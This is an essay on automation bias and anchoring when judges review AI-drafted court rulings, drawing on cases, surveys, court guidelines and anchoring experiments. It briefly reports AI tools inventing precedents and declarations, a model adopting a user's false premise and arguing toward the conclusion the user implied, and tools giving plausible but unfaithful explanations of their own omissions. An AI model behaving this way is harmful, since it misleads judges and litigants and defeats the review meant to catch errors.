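# Automation bias and anchoring in judges' review of AI-generated drafts

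## What automation bias and anchoring mean for a judge reading an AI draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own search and assessment. Anchoring is the tendency for an initial number, text or proposal to influence a later judgment, even when the person means to judge afresh. Psychologists studied both long before language models existed. Both now matter in court because judges in several countries receive AI drafts, which are rulings, or the reasons for them, written by a language model for a judge to review, change and sign. Courts commonly respond to the risk of error by requiring review. For instance, the US federal judiciary's interim guidance recommends that users check and independently verify everything an AI tool produces, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. Whether such a check keeps the decision with the judge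 depends a good deal on how the two biases affect her as she reviews the draft.

Suppose a judge must decide whether to block a new state law while a lawsuit against it proceeds. She has the parties' briefs, a stack of sworn declarations and a ten-page draft order from an AI tool. The draft is well written. It recounts the history of the case, quotes the statute, sets out the legal test, cites a dozen precedents and grants the request. She can check in minutes whether the precedents exist, but checking whether each one supports the proposition it is cited for takes longer. To learn whether the draft omits the state's best argument, she has to read the briefs as if there were no draft, and then the tool has saved her little more than some typing.

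US District Judge Henry T. Wingate issued an order of roughly this kind in July 2025, temporarily blocking a Mississippi law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), an appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the statute that its text does not contain, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. In October 2026 the appeals court vacated the injunction that had followed and sent the case to another judge. The court called the orders "sloppy edicts", as quoted in Law360's *'Grave Errors'*.

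The facts don't establish that this was automation bias. According to Wingate, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which then reached the docket without the usual review in chambers. If so, no reviewer over-trusted the text, because the review never happened. Two days after the order appeared, the state's lawyers pointed out errors, and the court replaced it with a corrected version that still cited an appeals court decision that does not exist. By then the people in chambers had good reason to distrust the text, but they still missed the false citation, whether through trust, haste or something else.

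### Trust in a source and the pull of a starting point

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider this wording adequate for legal use but too simple for psychology. Researchers have documented the tendency in aviation, medicine and public administration, and trace it to technical, social and organisational causes as well as individual habits of mind. Even a careful judge may therefore over-rely on an AI draft when the tool is badly designed and the caseload is heavy.

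The resulting mistakes take two forms. If the ten-page draft cites a precedent that does not exist and the judge signs it, she has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong suggestion from the machine. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. She would make one if the state had argued that these plaintiffs have no right to sue and she never considered the point because the draft left it out. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards, because a missing argument leaves nothing in the draft to look up. The faults in the Mississippi order, by contrast, were visible on the page, which helps explain how the state's lawyers could object within two days.

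Unlike automation bias, anchoring can occur even when people have no reason to trust the source. In a classic experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 percent for those who saw 10 and 45 percent for those who saw 65. Psychologists have offered two main explanations. People may start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or the anchor may bring to mind evidence that fits it.

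Automation bias depends on what the reader believes about the source of a draft, but anchoring can occur whatever she believes. If a judge believes that a summer intern wrote the ten-page draft, any special deference to the machine should disappear, but she still starts from a text that grants the request, and that can still anchor her. Now suppose she studies the file, decides to deny the request, and only then consults the AI tool. If she drops a sound conclusion because the tool's output favours granting, she has deferred to a machine that did not set her starting point.

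Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act mentions, and that the Act addresses it by requiring providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of it. A judge could know that language models invent cases, check every citation for that reason, and still be anchored by the draft, taking her list of issues, order of topics and provisional outcome from its first page.

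A judge reading an AI draft is prone to both biases at once. Lawyers learn to treat orderly prose as some evidence that the writer has read the file, and this works tolerably well for human drafters. But a language model can produce equally orderly pages that include an invented declaration, so the same habit leads judges to trust AI drafts too much. As an anchor, a draft gives the judge much more to start from than a number on a wheel. It already contains reasons why the proposed outcome might be right, in the form in which she would publish them, so she does not have to search her memory for any. Editing may strengthen the effect, because a judge who has worked hard to rewrite thirty sentences may feel that the order is hers even if the outcome and the choice of issues have not changed.

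A judge who reads an AI draft before researching the question has no answer of their own to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a federal judge whose law clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI memo were fake. The clerk had already done the research, so she could compare the AI's answer with her own.

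### A score, a recommendation and a full draft

Courts had statistical tools long before they had language models, and the two kinds of output leave a judge with very different amounts of work. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial might see a risk score of 6 out of 10, which estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court. She still has to decide how much risk is too much, weigh the score against everything else she knows about the defendant, choose an outcome and justify it. Disagreeing with the score takes almost no extra effort, because she can give it little weight and carry on with work she had to do anyway.

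A yes/no recommendation ("release" or "detain") goes further, since it includes a view on how much risk is acceptable. A judge who disagrees must override it in a single, visible decision, which some courts may want her to explain. But she writes her own reasons either way, so agreeing and disagreeing take about the same amount of writing.

A full draft gives the judge the outcome and the reasons together, and she can agree by signing it. Small disagreements also take little effort, because she can strike a sentence. But if she disagrees with the result, which matters most to the parties, she has to discard most of a ten-page draft and write new pages, perhaps at the end of a long day, on a question where the draft's answer is at least arguable.

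A draft does, however, give a judge more to check than a bare score. If a score is off, she will seldom be able to tell. With a draft, she can test each fact and authority against the file, so an attentive reader has more chances to notice an error. This probably helps with some errors and not with others. Anyone who looks up an invented precedent will easily catch it, but a slanted choice of facts is harder to catch because every sentence may be true.

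Findings about one kind of output therefore do not automatically apply to another. Much of the research on algorithm-assisted decisions concerns scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, describes laboratory studies in which participants predict reoffending with or without a risk assessment, comparisons of outcomes before and after a tool was introduced, and the first randomised field trial of such assessments with judges. In none of these studies does a judge receive fully drafted reasons to sign.

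### Measuring over-reliance

A judge who follows a machine has not necessarily made a mistake, since the machine is often right. The harmful part needs a narrower name. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice in cases that the same kind of reader, unaided, would have decided correctly. As a measure:

over-reliance = (error rate with wrong advice) − (unaided error rate on the same cases)

Its counterpart is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice in cases that the same kind of reader, unaided, would have decided wrongly.

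Some invented figures show how the two combine. Judges working alone get 20% of cases wrong. Wrong advice raises their error rate to 45%, so over-reliance is 25 percentage points. Correct advice lowers it to 8%, a gain of 12 points. The advice is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | 100 | 20 | 45 | +25 |
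| Advice is right | 900 | 180 | 72 | −108 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 117 | −83 |

Total errors fall from 20% to 11.7%. The tool helps on average, but over-reliance still causes about 25 litigants in every thousand to lose a correct decision that an unaided judge would have given them. With these error rates, the tool would stop reducing total errors only if roughly a third of its advice were wrong (12 divided by 37, or 32%).

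If the judges in this example signed every piece of advice unread, they would be wrong exactly when the advice was wrong, in 10% of cases, compared with 11.7% when they think about it. Average accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether review is working, and it gets worse as the tool improves. A court could report falling error rates while its judges caught almost none of the tool's mistakes.

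The words "on the same cases" in the definition also matter, because machines and people often find the same cases hard. If unaided judges would have got 40% of those hundred wrong-advice cases wrong, an error rate of 45% means over-reliance of 5 points. Comparing the 45% with the overall figure of 20% would give 25 points and overstate the harm fivefold. A fair test needs a comparison group that decides the same cases without advice.

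Measuring automation bias also requires knowing the right answer, and courts often don't have one. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a main obstacle to enforcing the AI Act's provision, because proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires some idea of what the undistorted decision would have been. A researcher can check whether a cited case exists, but there may be no answer that all competent judges would accept on whether the harm to the plaintiffs outweighs the state's interest. Experiments with legal readers avoid this problem by planting known errors, which works well for false citations and less well for questions of judgment. A draft can also reach a defensible outcome by relying on an invented precedent, and the researcher then has to decide whether to count that as one error or none.

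### How common the practice is

Few American federal judges say they use AI for drafting. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to 502 federal judges, a random sample from each of four types of court, and 112 replied. More than 60% of them had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. For documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, 1.8% used AI to draft them and 2.7% to edit them.

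The drafting figure represents about two of 110 respondents. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives the survey's overall margin of error as roughly nine points either way. With only two such replies, the share among all federal judges could easily be several times higher. Judges may also understate their use. Fifteen of those who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had reported in an earlier answer that they used an AI tool, three of them weekly.

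A larger gap is that the 1.8% covers the judges' own use, while law clerks write the first drafts of much of what a federal judge signs. Some respondents did not know whether their staff used AI. Their chambers' rules vary. 20.4% formally prohibit AI use by staff, 24.1% have no official policy, and one judge permits it but does not let AI generate the content of orders. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges, Wingate and Julien Xavier Neals of New Jersey, attributed their faulty opinions to staff. A judge in that position may be reviewing an AI draft without knowing it, and she will then trust it as much as she trusts the clerk.

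The survey closed on December 19, 2025, and practice has probably changed since. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that by March 2026 federal judges were increasingly trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. A procedural history is usually the first part of an order that a reader sees.

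## Three views of what a judge's review achieves

Judges and lawyers who have written about AI drafts disagree about what review can do. Some think review comes too late, because a judge who starts from a finished draft takes her idea of the case from that draft. Some judges who use the tools reply that the decision is still theirs, because they decide the case before any AI writes it up. Others think AI drafts should be compared with the rulings litigants get now, from judges who are short of time and often sign what a clerk wrote.

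### A finished draft has already set the premises

On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI, which the courts announced four days later. The guidelines followed a March report in La Presse that a Quebec judge's decision had cited case law that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

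In the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the chief judges advise against using AI to assess evidence, characterise facts, work out the outcome, or write any part of a decision's reasoning or orders. A judge may consider asking AI for a chronology built from facts she has already identified, a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, or a search within a document she supplies. She may also have it correct the language of texts she has written, except draft judgments, an exception that CFJC Today leaves out. The reason for the exception is probably confidentiality, since the courts also tell judges not to give draft judgments to any AI tool, and they have no approved, secure tool of their own. If so, the exception may lapse once they have one, but the objection to AI-written reasons would remain.

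Much of that objection concerns responsibility. In the accompanying press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the four chief judges declare that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). That objection would hold even if every judge reviewed every draft perfectly. The psychological argument is in a self-assessment checklist at the end of the guidelines. Under the heading of cognitive anchoring, a judge asks herself whether she did her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using generated text as the starting point for writing her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. If she has any doubt, the courts advise her to abstain.

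The advice to work out and record an analysis beforehand comes close to a decide-first rule, which requires a judge to reach and record a conclusion before seeing any AI output on it. The advice against starting from generated text goes further, because it applies even to a judge who has made up her mind. The guidelines are only recommendations, and the courts describe the checklist as optional.

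The stricter advice makes sense given what a judge still has to do after deciding. If she has decided to block the state law, she still has to choose which of the state's arguments deserve a full answer, how firmly to state each finding, and how to handle the one declaration that weighs against her decision. An AI draft comes with these choices already made and doesn't show the alternatives, so she would have to think of them herself to review the choices properly.

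The Norwegian Bar Association made the psychological case more directly in October 2026, when it responded to draft guidance from Norway's courts administration. The guidance would let judges use AI for tasks such as summarizing the facts, proofreading, checking consistency and making templates based on earlier cases. The association warned that a well-written and seemingly balanced AI draft can "set the premises for the further analysis" even when the judge meant to use AI only as a tool (quoted in Swedish in Gräsberg 2026, *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*). It doesn't want judges to use AI to assess evidence, apply the law or give reasons. It might accept help with language and structure, but only after the judge has finished the text herself.

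The association calls this danger automation bias, but its description sounds more like anchoring, so warning judges that language models make mistakes would not remove it.

Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, researchers at the University of Amsterdam, think the influence can begin even earlier. According to Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (2026), they warn that AI can affect what judges notice in a case and consider important, as well as what they decide. They call this risk a loss of the *rechterlijke blik*, roughly a judge's eye for a case.

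If they are right, the distinction Quebec's courts draw will be hard to maintain. The courts would let AI report who said what and in what order, and leave the judge to decide what is relevant. But a two-page summary of a day's testimony omits nearly all of it, and the judge is unlikely to recognize the relevance of testimony she has never seen. Checking the summary against its source, as the courts require, confirms what the summary says, but she would have to read the whole transcript to learn what else the witness said.

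Ho and Martin (2026) describe an omission of this kind in *An AI Playground for the Courts*. They asked an AI agent to analyse a US agency's repeal of its environmental review rules, which had drawn 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes the agent produced a structured memo with precise citations, which they considered a very useful starting point. They then checked its search record and found that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memo could not have known which objections it missed.

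Following this view means giving up much of the time that AI could save. Quebec's courts accept that loss, and warn judges that checking can cancel the apparent gain. But they cite no experiment showing that a draft changes what a trained judge decides. The Superior Court had also recently tried a more permissive approach. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported on a pilot that let about 20 judges use AI for draft judgments but not for deciding cases.

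### The judge decides and the tool writes

Some judges see the danger in using AI before they have decided a case, and less harm in letting it write the ruling afterward. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for more than 20 years, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows particularly well, after he has settled on the judgment. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, also quotes Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles County Superior Court and Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, who use AI to help draft orders. All three say they do not rely on it to decide how to rule, though only Rodriguez describes drafting as a step after the decision.

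On their account, an AI draft is much like the templates judges and clerks already use for routine orders. Patterson says adding facts and case law to a draft always takes less time than starting from scratch. A judge who has already decided the outcome and her reasons for it can also check the draft against them. She should notice if a paragraph reaches her result on a ground she rejected, and she has less reason to defer to the AI on the main question.

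This division of labour is also meant to respect a legal limit on delegating decisions. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that a Quebec judge annulled an arbitral award that relied on nonexistent precedents, and ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision to a language model.

Rodriguez was more cautious a year earlier. In *Judging AI* (2025), he wrote that he did not use AI to draft the orders he filed, and he listed anchoring and automation bias among the reasons AI should not replace a judge's decision. He did ask an AI tool to write findings and conclusions on a free-speech claim from a trial over a Texas election law, but only after his chambers had published its ruling on that claim.

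Only two or three of the dozen pages that came back were relevant. The others dealt with different parts of the election law and with parties who had not brought this claim, some of whom were no longer in the case. The tool applied the same constitutional test as Rodriguez, but he suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. He could see the problem because he had already worked through the question. A judge who read the draft before doing that work would have found the right legal test and had no reason to question why the tool chose it.

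Ho and Martin noticed something similar when they had a model write questions for judges to ask at oral argument. An issue that took up about half of the briefs also took up about half of the questions. Judges often use oral argument to ask about what the parties avoided. If AI drafts follow the briefs as closely, the side that files more pages will have more influence on the draft.

Rodriguez's test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models are far better. A judge who repeated the test today would probably get fewer irrelevant pages, which would help with drafting but would also remove the clumsiness that made Rodriguez wary.

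Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana, has given the clearest warning about timing. His *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* argues that a judge should read the record, hear the arguments and struggle with the hard questions before turning to AI. Otherwise, the tool may shape her analysis when it should only support it. He advises judges to start using AI on issues where they already know the answer, such as a straightforward motion to suppress evidence. Schlegel and Rodriguez also wrote a best-practice guide for judges with three others, which appeared in August 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026).

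Schlegel's main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. A language model often argues for the conclusion that the user's question implies. He thinks this suits lawyers, whose job is to argue for one side, but harms judges. Ho and Martin saw an example while testing how well a model could act as an advocate answering judges' questions. One question contained an invented account of what an earlier case had decided, and the model accepted it and reasoned from it.

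But the same tendency causes trouble for judges who decide first. If a judge has reached the wrong result and tells the tool what it is, she will probably get a long, confident draft supporting it. Deciding first protects her from being swayed by the tool's opinion, but it makes her more likely to keep her own mistaken one. She could instead ask for the best case against her decision. Rodriguez suggested in 2025 that judges use AI to question a finished draft, which is a different practice from having it write the ruling.

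Writing can also change a judge's mind. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the result seemed right until they tried to justify it. A human drafter who gets stuck may tell the judge, but a language model will almost always produce a draft. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicted that AI would make judicial opinions cheaper and more evenly available, but often less deliberative. If he is right, a judge who hands over the writing loses a test of her decision, even if she made that decision alone.

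It is also not clear how early the judge really decides. Before a hearing, Rodriguez usually has AI produce a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, and he may ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He told The Washington Post that in a hypothetical age-discrimination case he would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. Patterson describes asking a tool to analyse whether the law in the parties' filings supports them. Both judges may still decide for themselves, and Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and calls the tool "an extra set of eyes". But by then AI has helped select the material on which they decide, and a strict decide-first rule would not allow the tool to address a question before the judge had decided it.

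### Compared with the courts litigants have now

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told The Washington Post that judges "can't gamble with a technology that is not fully understood" and is known to invent things. Those who defend AI drafts by comparing them with judges' existing work would answer that litigants are already gambling, because their cases go to judges who get tired, have biases and carry more cases than they can study. Patterson points out that filings keep rising and some judges have no team of clerks.

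Ehrlich (2026) makes this case as a practising lawyer in California in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* He lists six things people want from a judge: accuracy, fidelity to the law, no personal stake in the result, emotional discipline, productivity and conscience. By conscience he means being able to recognise when a legally correct outcome is unacceptable and to look for a legitimate way round it. He thinks AI is well equipped for the first five, arguably better than human judges, but lacks conscience altogether.

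Ehrlich then sorts cases by what the judge must do. Most require the judge to apply settled rules to facts that nobody disputes at that stage, such as whether a filing deadline has passed or whether a contract contains an arbitration clause. He argues that AI may make rulings in these cases better and more consistent. Other cases, including many constitutional ones, require the judge to resolve a conflict of values, and he considers human judges essential for those. He leaves aside trials where the judge must decide whom to believe.

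Some evidence supports his low estimate of unaided legal work. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in roughly 75% of comparisons. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of the answers from one of their colleagues. Ho and Martin also tested a research tool against a 43-page appendix to a 2010 dissent, in which Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal office heads whom the president could remove only for cause. In under an hour, the tool found 93% of them and at least eight more who plausibly met Breyer's criteria. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

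So omission errors are not new, and even a careful Supreme Court chambers can make them. But neither comparison involved a judge reviewing an AI draft of a ruling. They show that the tool can be better than a person at a legal task, but the tool also missed some of what Breyer's chambers had found. A judge who used both lists would have done better than with either alone, provided she treated the tool's list as an addition to her own.

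Supporters also hope that AI will help people who cannot afford lawyers. The Nation (2026) quotes Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, who expects cheaper legal assistance to "democratize justice". The magazine objects that these systems are proprietary, that no one can examine their reasoning or argue against it on appeal, and that their owners can alter them in secret. This objection has less force when a judge signs written reasons, because an appeals court can review those reasons whoever drafted them. But the court cannot tell from the reasons which argument the tool left out, or whether the judge considered it.

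Ehrlich's favourable account of AI's accuracy assumes that someone checks its output. But he points out that courts want AI because they are short of time, which will also make checking hard. This may be the most awkward problem for his view. He therefore wants courts to verify drafts routinely and not presume that they are correct.

Without that condition, an unread draft would be acceptable whenever the tool makes fewer mistakes than the judge. Ehrlich keeps the condition, partly because he relies on the judge's conscience. A case that looks routine may turn out to have an unacceptable answer, and the judge can act on this only if she notices it. If she works from a draft in which the case appears routine and the troubling fact gets half a sentence or none, she may never feel the discomfort Ehrlich relies on. He expects lawyers to fill this gap by telling the judge when a case calls for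 human judgment.

In his most practical proposal, which also gives the lawyers a larger part, Ehrlich imagines a court that openly presents an AI-drafted tentative opinion and asks the lawyers what it got wrong. One division of California's Court of Appeal, in Riverside, sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before oral argument. Ehrlich has heard its justices discuss "what the tentative says" as if the author were not in the room, and he infers that a research attorney wrote most or all of it.

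This would add a reviewer who knows the file and badly wants to find the mistake, like the state's lawyers in the Mississippi case. It would work less well for people without a lawyer, who are among those Bibas hopes to help. Judges would also still see a draft before hearing argument, which worries the Norwegian Bar Association. The side the draft rules against would have to argue against a text that already reads like the court's opinion.

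### How far the tool resembles a law clerk

Much of the comparative case rests on law clerks, often recent graduates, who research cases and draft opinions for American judges. Justice Horace Gray of the Supreme Court hired the first one and paid him personally, and in 1886 Congress began to fund clerks for the Court. Today federal district judges can hire two or three clerks and appellate judges four. Ehrlich says that judges have had such help for about 140 years and that the profession adapted to it "without crisis", and regards generative AI as arguably the next step.

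Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, has made a similar argument about writing in general. In a passage from *Against AI-shaming* (2026), quoted in Willison's *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026), he observes that important people constantly have others write for them and that everyone has learned to ignore it. If we shame ordinary people for using AI, he argues, we should shame the powerful for using staff. In December 2026 he turned to the courts with *Against AI-Shaming v2: Welcome Judges!*, subtitled "On the rise of AI written judicial opinions".

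Lessig's passage is persuasive about consistency in assigning blame. If a judge may sign an opinion that a 27-year-old clerk wrote, signing an AI draft cannot be wrong merely because she did not write it. But the comparison is weaker on whether she can review both kinds of draft equally well.

A judge can ask a clerk why a draft says nothing about the state's argument that the plaintiffs have no right to sue. The clerk may say that he read the argument and thought it hopeless, or admit that he missed it. The judge learns something about the rest of the draft from either answer. An AI tool will also answer, but it may generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it omitted the argument. Quebec's courts treat this as a basic limit, and their guidelines state that generative AI cannot explain its own reasoning in the legal sense.

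The tool may be easier to examine than a clerk because its searches can be recorded. Ho and Martin discovered the ten-result limit from the record of the agent's searches, and few clerks could list every search they ran a week earlier. The record helps only if the product lets users see it and somebody reads it. A busy judge who gets only the memo cannot check the searches or ask a person about them.

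Judges also choose their clerks and work beside them. Over a year a judge learns that one clerk is excellent on procedure and careless with dates, and she reads his drafts accordingly. It is harder to learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses when the vendor may change the underlying model without her noticing. A clerk's blind spots also affect only one chambers, whereas hundreds of judges may use the same model. Ho and Martin warn that judges who consult language models on the ordinary meaning of words, and treat the answers as neutral, may hand influence over interpretation to the companies that trained the models.

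Rodriguez compared an AI tool with his clerks and interns. The clerks and interns summarised trial testimony far more slowly than the usual rate of about 25 pages an hour, which he attributed to their wish to be exacting, while the tool answered in seconds. On curbside voting, he found an intern's summary a bit more focused than the tool's, and it would have been more useful to paste into an opinion. He admits that the comparison was uneven, because the intern had worked from one witness on one day and the tool from testimony across the trial. It was also a single comparison, and other models have since overtaken the one he used.

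Defenders of AI drafts can fairly reply that clerks are inexperienced, make mistakes and may tell a judge what she wants to hear. These faults also weaken the clerkship precedent. If a finished text anchors its reader, a clerk's draft does too, perhaps more strongly because the judge trusts the clerk. The long history of clerkships shows that the profession accepts opinions drafted by others, but it is weak evidence that judges catch the errors in them, because a missing argument that nobody noticed would not have caused a crisis.

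The comparison also assumes that the judge knows which kind of help she is getting. If a clerk has used the tool without telling her, her usual safeguard of questioning him is of little use, because he may never have done the research. She then loses the independent check that made clerks' drafts tolerable.

### Where the views part

The three positions rest on different factual assumptions, and on one question of value that facts alone cannot settle.

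1. Does a starting point move a trained judge? The Norwegian Bar Association's argument depends on it. Judges have training, a full file and a duty to give reasons, any of which might weaken an anchor. If drafts barely move them, Quebec's advice against AI-written reasons would have to rest on responsibility and confidentiality. If drafts move them a good deal, editing an AI draft is a poor substitute for writing, and the clerk's draft deserves more suspicion than it gets.

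2. Do experts catch wrong advice from a machine? Judges who let AI write after they decide need a high catch rate, meaning the share of material errors in a draft that the reviewer finds and corrects. So does Ehrlich, who assumes that standard citation checks will find invented cases. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation in which leading legal research products produced false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The vendors told The Washington Post that their tools have improved a lot since. Fewer errors would help litigants, though a reader who seldom finds one may also stop looking.

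3. Do judges defer in practice? A bias that appears in an experiment may matter little in court if judges distrust the tool or ignore it. Judges' own accounts do not settle this, since someone whose list of issues came from a draft may sincerely believe that she chose it. Courts' experience with risk scores is relevant here, and so are trials of AI assistants with sitting judges in Pakistan and Quebec.

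4. Do safeguards work? Everyone who wants judges to think before they consult AI, from Schlegel to Quebec's chief judges, assumes that an earlier conclusion will survive contact with the tool's answer. Researchers can test that. They also need to find out whether judges keep to such a rule on a heavy day, since recording a conclusion takes time and Quebec's courts leave the practice to each judge.

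5. What should courts compare AI-assisted judging with? Ehrlich looks to overburdened courts, Quebec's chief judges to a judge who reasons through the case herself. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar in Toronto, argues that any claim that AI improves judging presupposes an ideal of good judging, as Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) reports. Her own ideal draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. Someone who counts only wrong outcomes could accept a tool that lowers the total, even if judges rarely catch its mistakes. Someone who believes that a litigant is owed a person's attention will object to a correct ruling that the judge barely read, and a lower error rate does not answer that objection.

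## Do starting points move trained judges?

Starting points do move judges in experiments, at least when the starting point is a number and the case is hypothetical. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published tests of 167 federal magistrate judges for several common errors of judgment, including anchoring. In the anchoring test, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff, the company admitted fault, and the judges had only to set the damages. Half the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for such a suit in federal court. The motion was frivolous, and virtually all of them denied it. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports that they then awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who saw no motion awarded $1,249,000. The $75,000 figure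 seems to have lowered the average award by 29%, even though the judges had just rejected it.

### Numbers that judges should have ignored

The same team later gave judges numbers they were legally required to disregard. In one experiment, the judges imagined they had presided over failed settlement talks. They awarded less if they knew the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000, and more if they knew he had refused less than $10 million, although they had read a reminder that such information is inadmissible at trial. Bankruptcy judges set a higher interest rate on a trucker's loan when they knew the original rate was 21%, although the Supreme Court had ruled the original rate irrelevant. Administrative law judges valued a dismissed worker's mental anguish at a median of $6,250. When the worker mentioned that someone on a court television show had won $415,300, the median was $50,000.

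In their 2015 article, Rachlinski and colleagues added four studies with more than 600 trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The table gives some of the results, using means for sentences and medians for awards.

| What the researchers changed | Judges compared | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a manslaughter sentence in months instead of years | 131 American judges | 9.7 years | 5.5 years |
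| Mentioned a $750,000 cap on damages | 58 new New York judges | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Had judges sentence a killer before an unrelated, lesser offender (sentence for the lesser crime) | 71 military judges | 1.15 years | 1.61 years |
| The same | 39 Arizona judges | 0.56 years | 0.82 years |
| The same | 62 Dutch judges | 0.14 years | 0.76 years |
| Had the plaintiff mention a $150,000 television award | 71 Ohio judges | $750,000 | $500,000 |
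| Had the plaintiff mention a $10 million television award | 70 Ohio judges | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |

The order of sentencing is probably the most telling of these, because one defendant's sentence has no bearing on what an unrelated defendant deserves. Sentencing the lesser crime first shortened the manslaughter sentence from 8.52 years to 6.65 among military judges, but made no significant difference in Arizona or the Netherlands. The $10 million award in Ohio raised the median award, but a test that compared the whole range of awards found no significant effect.

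*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) had experienced legal professionals in Germany consider an openly random sentencing demand before choosing a sentence. In one experiment the researchers told participants that the demand had been set by chance, and in another the participants threw dice to produce it themselves. Their sentences still moved towards the demand. Rachlinski and colleagues treat the dice experiment as the only direct evidence, before their own 2015 studies, that a plainly irrelevant number affects judges. They add that using dice in sentencing is strange and may have made the judges take the study less seriously.

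*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months. That difference is about 36% of the gap between the demands. Ordinary people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment moved by the same share, 20 points out of 55. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but it gives no sign that the judges' training protected them.

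### How large the effect is

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. They measured the effect in standard deviations, which compare the shift with the ordinary spread of answers. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. These figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62 when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. At 0.40, about 66% of anchored decisions would fall on the anchor's side of the average unanchored decision, compared with 50% if the anchor had no effect.

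The correction matters for the German experiments because they were small, and effects found in small experiments tend to be overestimated. The three on sentencing had 42, 39 and 52 participants, divided between a high and a low demand. An experiment needs about 41 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, so these could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

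The pooled studies offer some evidence on whether training, a full file and a duty to give reasons weaken an anchor. In the studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, legal professionals moved somewhat less than laypeople (0.49 against 0.64), but the difference could be chance. Written cases of more than 1,000 words produced a smaller effect than shorter ones in those studies (0.43 against 0.55), but length made almost no difference in studies that compared high and low anchors. A thousand words is very little beside a real court file, so whether a long record protects against anchoring remains mostly untested.

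The evidence on whether having to give reasons reduces anchoring is even thinner, and two accounts of it conflict. Rachlinski and colleagues report that the administrative law judges in the television-award experiment moved just as readily when they had to explain their decisions. Bystranowski and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that accountability helps. Rachlinski and colleagues' account seems safer because they ran the experiment, though other research outside courts has found that having to justify a choice weakens anchoring.

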